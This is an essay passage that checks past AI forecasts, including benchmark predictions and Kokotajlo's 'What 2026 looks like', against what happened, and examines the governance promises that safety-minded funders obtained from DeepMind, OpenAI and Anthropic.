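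By September 2024 an OpenAI model was solving about 95% of the MATH problems, while a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad had solved about 90%. The trend in the 2021 forecasts had pointed to 80% by about 2028. In May 2026 an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page argued that classic reasoning tests were finished, because a new test can no longer be all of text-only, short, easy to mark and something that experts do better than AI.

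The forecasters erred in the opposite direction on the image test, where resistance to deliberately altered inputs improved more slowly than they expected. This may be the more important result for safety funders, because it concerns how reliable AI systems are when someone tries to make them fail.

### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published a different kind of forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as though that account were true, and continued in this way to 2026. The table compares some of his claims with what happened.

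| Year in the story | What Kokotajlo wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies adapt language models into chatbots, and people pay for them because they are fun | ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and earn it back within about a year | Roughly right |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
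| 2024 | Excitement fades, and new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong on both |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2025 | Researchers care less about size and more about letting models run longer before they answer | Largely right |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | It happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing a machine |
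| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious paid work | Right |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda splits the internet into separate political territories | Mostly did not happen |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (February 2025) scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before. The scorer spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers mean little. Some claims also count as right only on a generous reading. The scorer was especially impressed by the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but the interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) noted that companies did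 train some.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra's date but took much of his arithmetic from her report. He expected compute to get cheaper and methods to improve about 50% faster than she did, and spending to grow a little more slowly.

He later said that his median for advanced AI at that time was about 2029. He had also drafted a chapter for 2027 in which AI takes over the world, but never finished it. Many people who found his story reasonable expected advanced AI much later, and he wanted them to know where he thought the story led. His good record on chatbots and training compute makes the takeover ending somewhat more credible, but it is a much larger claim than any he has got right.

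### Capability and money are separate errors

Cotra, the survey respondents and Steinhardt's entrants all seem to have underrated how fast AI would improve at language or mathematics. Forecasts about companies and money erred in both directions. Jones expected Google and Facebook to move within months, and Kokotajlo expected chip factories to open sooner than they did. But Kokotajlo expected export controls two years later than they came, and the essayist Gwern Branwen doubted in 2020 that many organisations would follow OpenAI.

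A longer record suggests that deals, more than companies in general, are hard to predict. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions and marks them the next year, got 16 of the 30 predictions from its 2018 to 2021 editions fully right and 3 partly right. Across the 2018 to 2024 editions, counting a partly right answer as half, it scored 63% on research and 75% on what companies would build and sell, but only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics. The last two categories had four predictions each, and the scores rest on the report's own marking. Many of the wrong predictions were wrong about timing. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, which did happen, but later than predicted.

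These forecasts were therefore of limited use for judging a laboratory as an organisation. The survey's 32 tasks and Cotra's four steps concerned what machines could do and what they would cost. They included no estimate of, for example, how likely OpenAI's non-profit was to stay in control.

### Forecasts that came too early, and the danger of picking winners

Some forecasters expected progress sooner than it came. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as human staff by about 2024. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later grading that uses slightly earlier dates, lists this as not yet achieved. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo recalled that Dario Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by the time of the interview. This is one person's recollection, and he didn't say when they had made the forecast, but it suggests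 that Amodei, who was right early about scaling, was still too optimistic about where it would lead by 2026.

Choosing the best forecaster afterwards exaggerates how much anyone could have known. If twenty people each have a 10% chance of writing an accurate story by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo got it all right before listing several things he got wrong, and its author had worked with him on his next forecast. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to show him a story of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. The challenge is fair, but there are too few comparable stories to tell how much of his success was skill.

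People also revise their memories. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that half a year after many researchers had dismissed GPT-3, others were saying they had predicted it all along. The survey and the contest are safer evidence because the organisers recorded everyone's answers before the results were known.

In August 2021, a funder could have read the researchers' forecast of advanced AI by about 2060 and Cotra's of about 2050, and Kokotajlo would have said something like 2029 if asked. The three defined advanced AI differently, and no scored record showed whose forecasts to trust. The chance of very advanced AI by 2030 was about 15% on the researchers' forecast, 10% on Cotra's and a little over 50% on Kokotajlo's, which averages to roughly one in four. An equal average gives Kokotajlo generous weight for a single writer, but even half that chance would have been high enough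 to plan for.

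## DeepMind and Anthropic, two other laboratories with safety-minded backers

Forecasts of AI progress did little to help funders judge whether a laboratory would keep its promises. DeepMind offered some evidence, because it had obtained a safety promise from Google almost two years before OpenAI was founded. Anthropic's first investors could look at what had happened to both DeepMind and OpenAI before investing. Jaan Tallinn put money into all three laboratories and also advised DeepMind.

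### Google's promise to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Their backers included the venture capital firms Horizons Ventures and Founders Fund, as well as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, according to a Wikipedia article reproduced on the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2023). On 26 January 2014, Google announced that it was buying DeepMind, after Facebook had reportedly dropped its talks with the company. Reports differ on the price, giving either $500 million or £400 million (about $660 million at the time).

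Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. The announcement left this out, and it became public through a leak to The Information, a news site. By 5 February, Lin and Selinger (2014) were asking in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board.

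In early 2017, Tallinn told The Guardian that, to the best of his knowledge, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google promised "a neutral ethics and safety board". He had invested in DeepMind but was not privy to the details of the negotiations.

Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had formally met. Hassabis had given one answer on the record, in January 2016, when he said that the board had convened, that its discussions were confidential, and that its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. A year later, a DeepMind spokesperson was still explaining how long it took to bring outside experts up to speed.

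DeepMind chose to be more open about a separate board for its work with British hospitals, which first met in June 2016. That board's members were named, and they were to be unpaid and free to speak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the main board. He said that it dealt with long-term questions, so doing it well was probably more important than doing it quickly, and that he could think of no other small company that had arranged to oversee how its buyer used its inventions. Both points are fair, but outsiders could not tell careful preparation from neglect.

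In October 2017 DeepMind announced an "ethics and society" unit to study the effects of new technologies on society (*Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, 2017). Such research is useful, but it gave nobody the power to block Google's decisions.

### What came out in 2019 and 2021

The promise was stronger on paper than outsiders had known. On 1 March 2019 the magazine *1843* published an article on DeepMind and Google, which the technology site 9to5Google summarised. Citing a person familiar with the transaction, the magazine reported that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

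This is a remarkable thing for a buyer to sign, but the clause on AGI would apply only once somebody decided that a system counted as AGI. Until then it gave the board no say over the decisions a company makes every year, such as those about products, military contracts and the speed of research. A company could keep such a promise for decades while doing almost everything that had worried the people who asked for it.

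In spring 2019 Google created an eight-member council to advise it on AI ethics, then shut it down about a week later after a row over one member's social views, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, the co-lead of its AI ethics research group. Google said she had removed confidential documents, according to Fortune (2021). These events concerned Google's own staff and advisers rather than DeepMind's, so they are indirect evidence about the DeepMind promise, but they do show that an ethics body has little protection when the company can dissolve it.

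DeepMind's leaders had meanwhile spent several years negotiating for more independence. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google ended the talks in April 2021, and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in May. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took this as effectively ending DeepMind's hopes for an independent legal structure and more control over research decisions. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would now review DeepMind's work, although Tallinn had described the promised board as neutral.

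| What happened | When | When outsiders could read about it |
|---|---|---|
| Google promised an ethics board | by January 2014 | within days, through a leak |
| The companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | before the sale | March 2019 |
| The board convened, by Hassabis's account | by January 2016 | January 2016, without names |
| DeepMind negotiated for more independence | several years up to April 2021 | May 2021 |

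Part of the explanation may be that the promise depended on particular people. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader keenest to press Google for the safety board, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. He left for a policy job at Google in December 2019, sixteen months before the talks ended.

### What funders could have learned from DeepMind

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Google had published nothing for almost two years about the board it had promised for DeepMind. This was weak evidence, since it could have been ordinary slowness. The sale of DeepMind was more informative. A laboratory with wealthy backers worried about AI safety had sold itself to one of the largest companies in the world within about four years of its founding. It could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and a steady flow of cash.

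By March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, the case was much better evidence, because the Guardian had published its article about two months earlier. Open Philanthropy had good reason to read the article, since it had named DeepMind as the other laboratory that best met its criteria. The article supported the decision to ask for a board seat, but it was also a reason to ask what would happen to that seat if OpenAI found a rich partner.

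A reader of the *1843* article in March 2019 should probably have become a little more hopeful about DeepMind, because a signed contract is more reliable than a verbal assurance. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company ten days later. A donor comparing the two could have noticed that both arrangements were strongest in the distant case of AGI or enormous profits, and much weaker in the years before.

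Singh's article appeared on 21 May 2021, a week before Anthropic announced its first investment round. The investors had probably agreed their terms before the article appeared, though Tallinn, with his history at DeepMind, may have heard about the talks earlier.

Later events make the promise look even weaker. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain as part of its response to ChatGPT. Around then, Hassabis told Mallaby that "OpenAI and Microsoft have literally parked the tanks on the lawn". In 2026 the researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind. By his account, he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons. In 2017 Tallinn had given an arms race in autonomous weapons as his example of what could go wrong if powerful AI went to the highest bidder.

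### Why Amodei's group left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. At least nine colleagues joined them at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on friendly terms and said the group's next project would probably focus more on research than products. But when Anthropic raised the $124 million, the *Financial Times* wrote of a "machine learning schism". Anthropic's own announcement gave no reason for the split.

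Two explanations have circulated for why Amodei left OpenAI. Karen Hao's 2025 book on the company describes a struggle in which Amodei wanted to scale quickly, get ahead of less careful competitors, and use the lead to make the models safe before releasing them. In her account, he felt that Altman had misled him when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product through Microsoft. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he did not leave because of the Microsoft deal or commercialisation as such. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 and that the disagreement was over how to do it.

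Both accounts have weaknesses. Amodei was by then running a company that sold AI to businesses, so he had a reason to play down any objection to selling it. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021 disputes that Hao is a reliable source on the company. But in both accounts, Amodei's group wanted to keep building larger models, which was the point that mattered most to an investor. They had fallen out with Altman over who should control those models and how.

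### What the first investors were buying

Anthropic was fairly clear about its plans in May 2021. It would use the $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Dario Amodei said the goal was to make research advances that would allow "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which the company would then deploy. He expected to concentrate on research at first. The announcement listed GPT-3 and the scaling laws among the team's past work. Four of the founders, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, had co-written the scaling-law paper of January 2020.

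Besides Tallinn and Moskovitz, the investors included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation that later became Polaris Ventures. Karnofsky, whose wife was Anthropic's president, reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest.

Funders could have worked out that Anthropic's first $124 million would not be enough. GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, so the whole sum would have bought one training run with about 25 times GPT-3's compute, leaving nothing for salaries or failed experiments. Kaplan's formula gives such a model a loss about 15% below GPT-3's. Within a year Anthropic had raised another $580 million. Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round and that Tallinn invested again. FTX's $500 million bought non-voting shares. The exchange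 collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

Tallinn has since said in online comments that Anthropic would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding money. He thinks the founders chose safety-minded investors because they didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He finds it plausible, though unclear, that having such investors helped Anthropic recruit.

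"Certainly" is probably too strong. In 2021 hardly anyone outside OpenAI was training models of GPT-3's size, and Microsoft's staff had been sceptical of scaling two years earlier. But the team that had built GPT-3 was obviously attractive to investors, and the investments by Schmidt and McClave suggest that money was available from people outside the group worried about AI risk.

Tallinn's broader policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, as a kind of hedge. Suppose someone pays $10 million for shares that will be worth $1 billion if AI advances fast and nothing if it doesn't. At a 30% chance of fast progress, the shares are worth $300 million on average, and the money arrives only if AI advances fast, when safety research is most urgent. The hedge fails if the investment itself makes that situation much more dangerous. Tallinn accepts that nobody can be sure whether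 the overall effect was good or bad.

He also concedes a version of the argument that one refusal makes little difference but many would. If every safety-minded investor reasons that somebody else will invest anyway, they all invest, and the laboratory gets their money and their endorsement. Some decision theorists therefore hold that people should choose as if deciding for everyone who thinks as they do. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubts that this theory works for human beings. He declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought would raise the risk, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn also hesitated over signalling approval, and he discussed the investment with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI at around that time. So the lead investor knew the main objections when he decided.

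### The disputed promise about the frontier

In this argument, the frontier means the most capable models that anyone has built or released. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing it, according to several people who discussed a comment of his that is no longer online. A writer who talked with Amodei at length in late October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best models and wait for a competitor to move before catching up.

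Some Anthropic employees have answered that this was never an explicit commitment, but something the company was generally trying to do at the time, closer to a strategic priority than a policy. Nobody seems to have found a public document that contains the promise. In a statement of views published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote of taking care in demonstrating new capabilities. Many readers took this as reassurance, but it is much vaguer than a promise to stay behind.

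Anthropic's conduct in 2022 fits the milder description. It had built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT but had not released it. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot. If so, Anthropic contributed to the product race even while holding its chatbot back, because OpenAI knew it had one. An investor who wanted to avoid such a race would have needed more than a promise of restraint.

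Anthropic told other investors something very different in a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023. The company described a future model that would need around 10²⁵ FLOP, some 30 times GPT-3's training compute. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". It is hard to see how a company planning for that could also plan to stay second.

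If Amodei had given Moskovitz and the later investors different impressions in the same month, I would think the uncharitable reading best fit the evidence.

A kinder reading is possible, because the October 2022 conversation came before ChatGPT and the fundraising document came after it. Amodei may have described a real practice that he later abandoned. It isn't clear when he spoke to Moskovitz, and the belief may not have played any part in the 2021 investment. Either way, the investors had only an impression from conversation, though they could have asked for a written term in a contract.

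### How Anthropic turned out

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals on most standard tests. Readers argued over whether the model advanced the frontier or only matched it. That argument is now largely moot, since Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index of model capability in September 2026.

Anthropic's business grew faster than almost anyone had planned for. Fortune reported that by late 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion and its revenue was heading for close to $10 billion a year, more than ten times the 2024 figure. Reuters, citing a source, put the annual rate above $65 billion by the end of July 2026. By then Amazon, Anthropic's cloud supplier, had invested billions of dollars in the company. CMSWire quotes Amodei calling himself "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI will improve, which is consistent with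 his work since 2017.

Anthropic did write some of its promises down. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to train and release more capable models only as fast as it could put adequate safety measures in place. It also created a trust with the right to choose a majority of its directors. Critics point out that the trustees took a long time to use this power and then picked technology executives such as Reed Hastings of Netflix. An employee replied that the trustees had no deadline and that finding the right person can take months. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on the board until 2024.

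Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can reasonably be defended, because a pause may achieve very little if an equally capable and less careful company continues, and Anthropic made the change openly through a process it had set out in advance. But competitors were always likely to be close behind, so Anthropic dropped the pledge in the circumstances it was most likely to face.

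### Could anyone have foreseen a safety-minded rival?

In March 2017, a fair estimate would probably have been a 5% to 10% chance that senior safety-minded staff would leave OpenAI within four years and found a competitor. OpenAI was a young non-profit full of people who worried about AI risk, and a breakaway group would have had no obvious source of money. Karnofsky was better placed than most to judge the odds, since he lived with two of OpenAI's researchers.

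The case for funding OpenAI, however, had a weakness that anybody could have spotted at the time. Open Philanthropy argued that a careful laboratory at the frontier was better than leaving the field to careless ones. That argument could justify any number of new laboratories, because people who came to distrust OpenAI could use it to start another, as OpenAI's founders had done when they worried about Google.

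By the summer of 2019 the chance had perhaps risen to 15% or 20%. OpenAI had taken investors and signed a deal with Microsoft, some of its safety staff had objected to the coin offering the year before, and GPT-2 had shown that a small team could build a leading language model. But employees now had a financial stake in staying, and they would lose access to Microsoft's computers if they left.

In May 2021, investors had to judge what Anthropic would become. DeepMind and OpenAI had each turned to a large technology company within about four years of starting. A standard rule for very small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%, chance that the next such laboratory would do the same. Two cases are weak evidence, but the scaling laws supported the same conclusion. Given who had founded Anthropic, it would also have been reasonable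 to estimate a 50% chance that it would be releasing the most capable models by 2025.

Tallinn led the round, so he was in the best position to ask for a written policy on frontier models, or for notice before Anthropic changed course. No such term has become public. Anthropic might well have refused one, since Tallinn has said it could have raised the money elsewhere.
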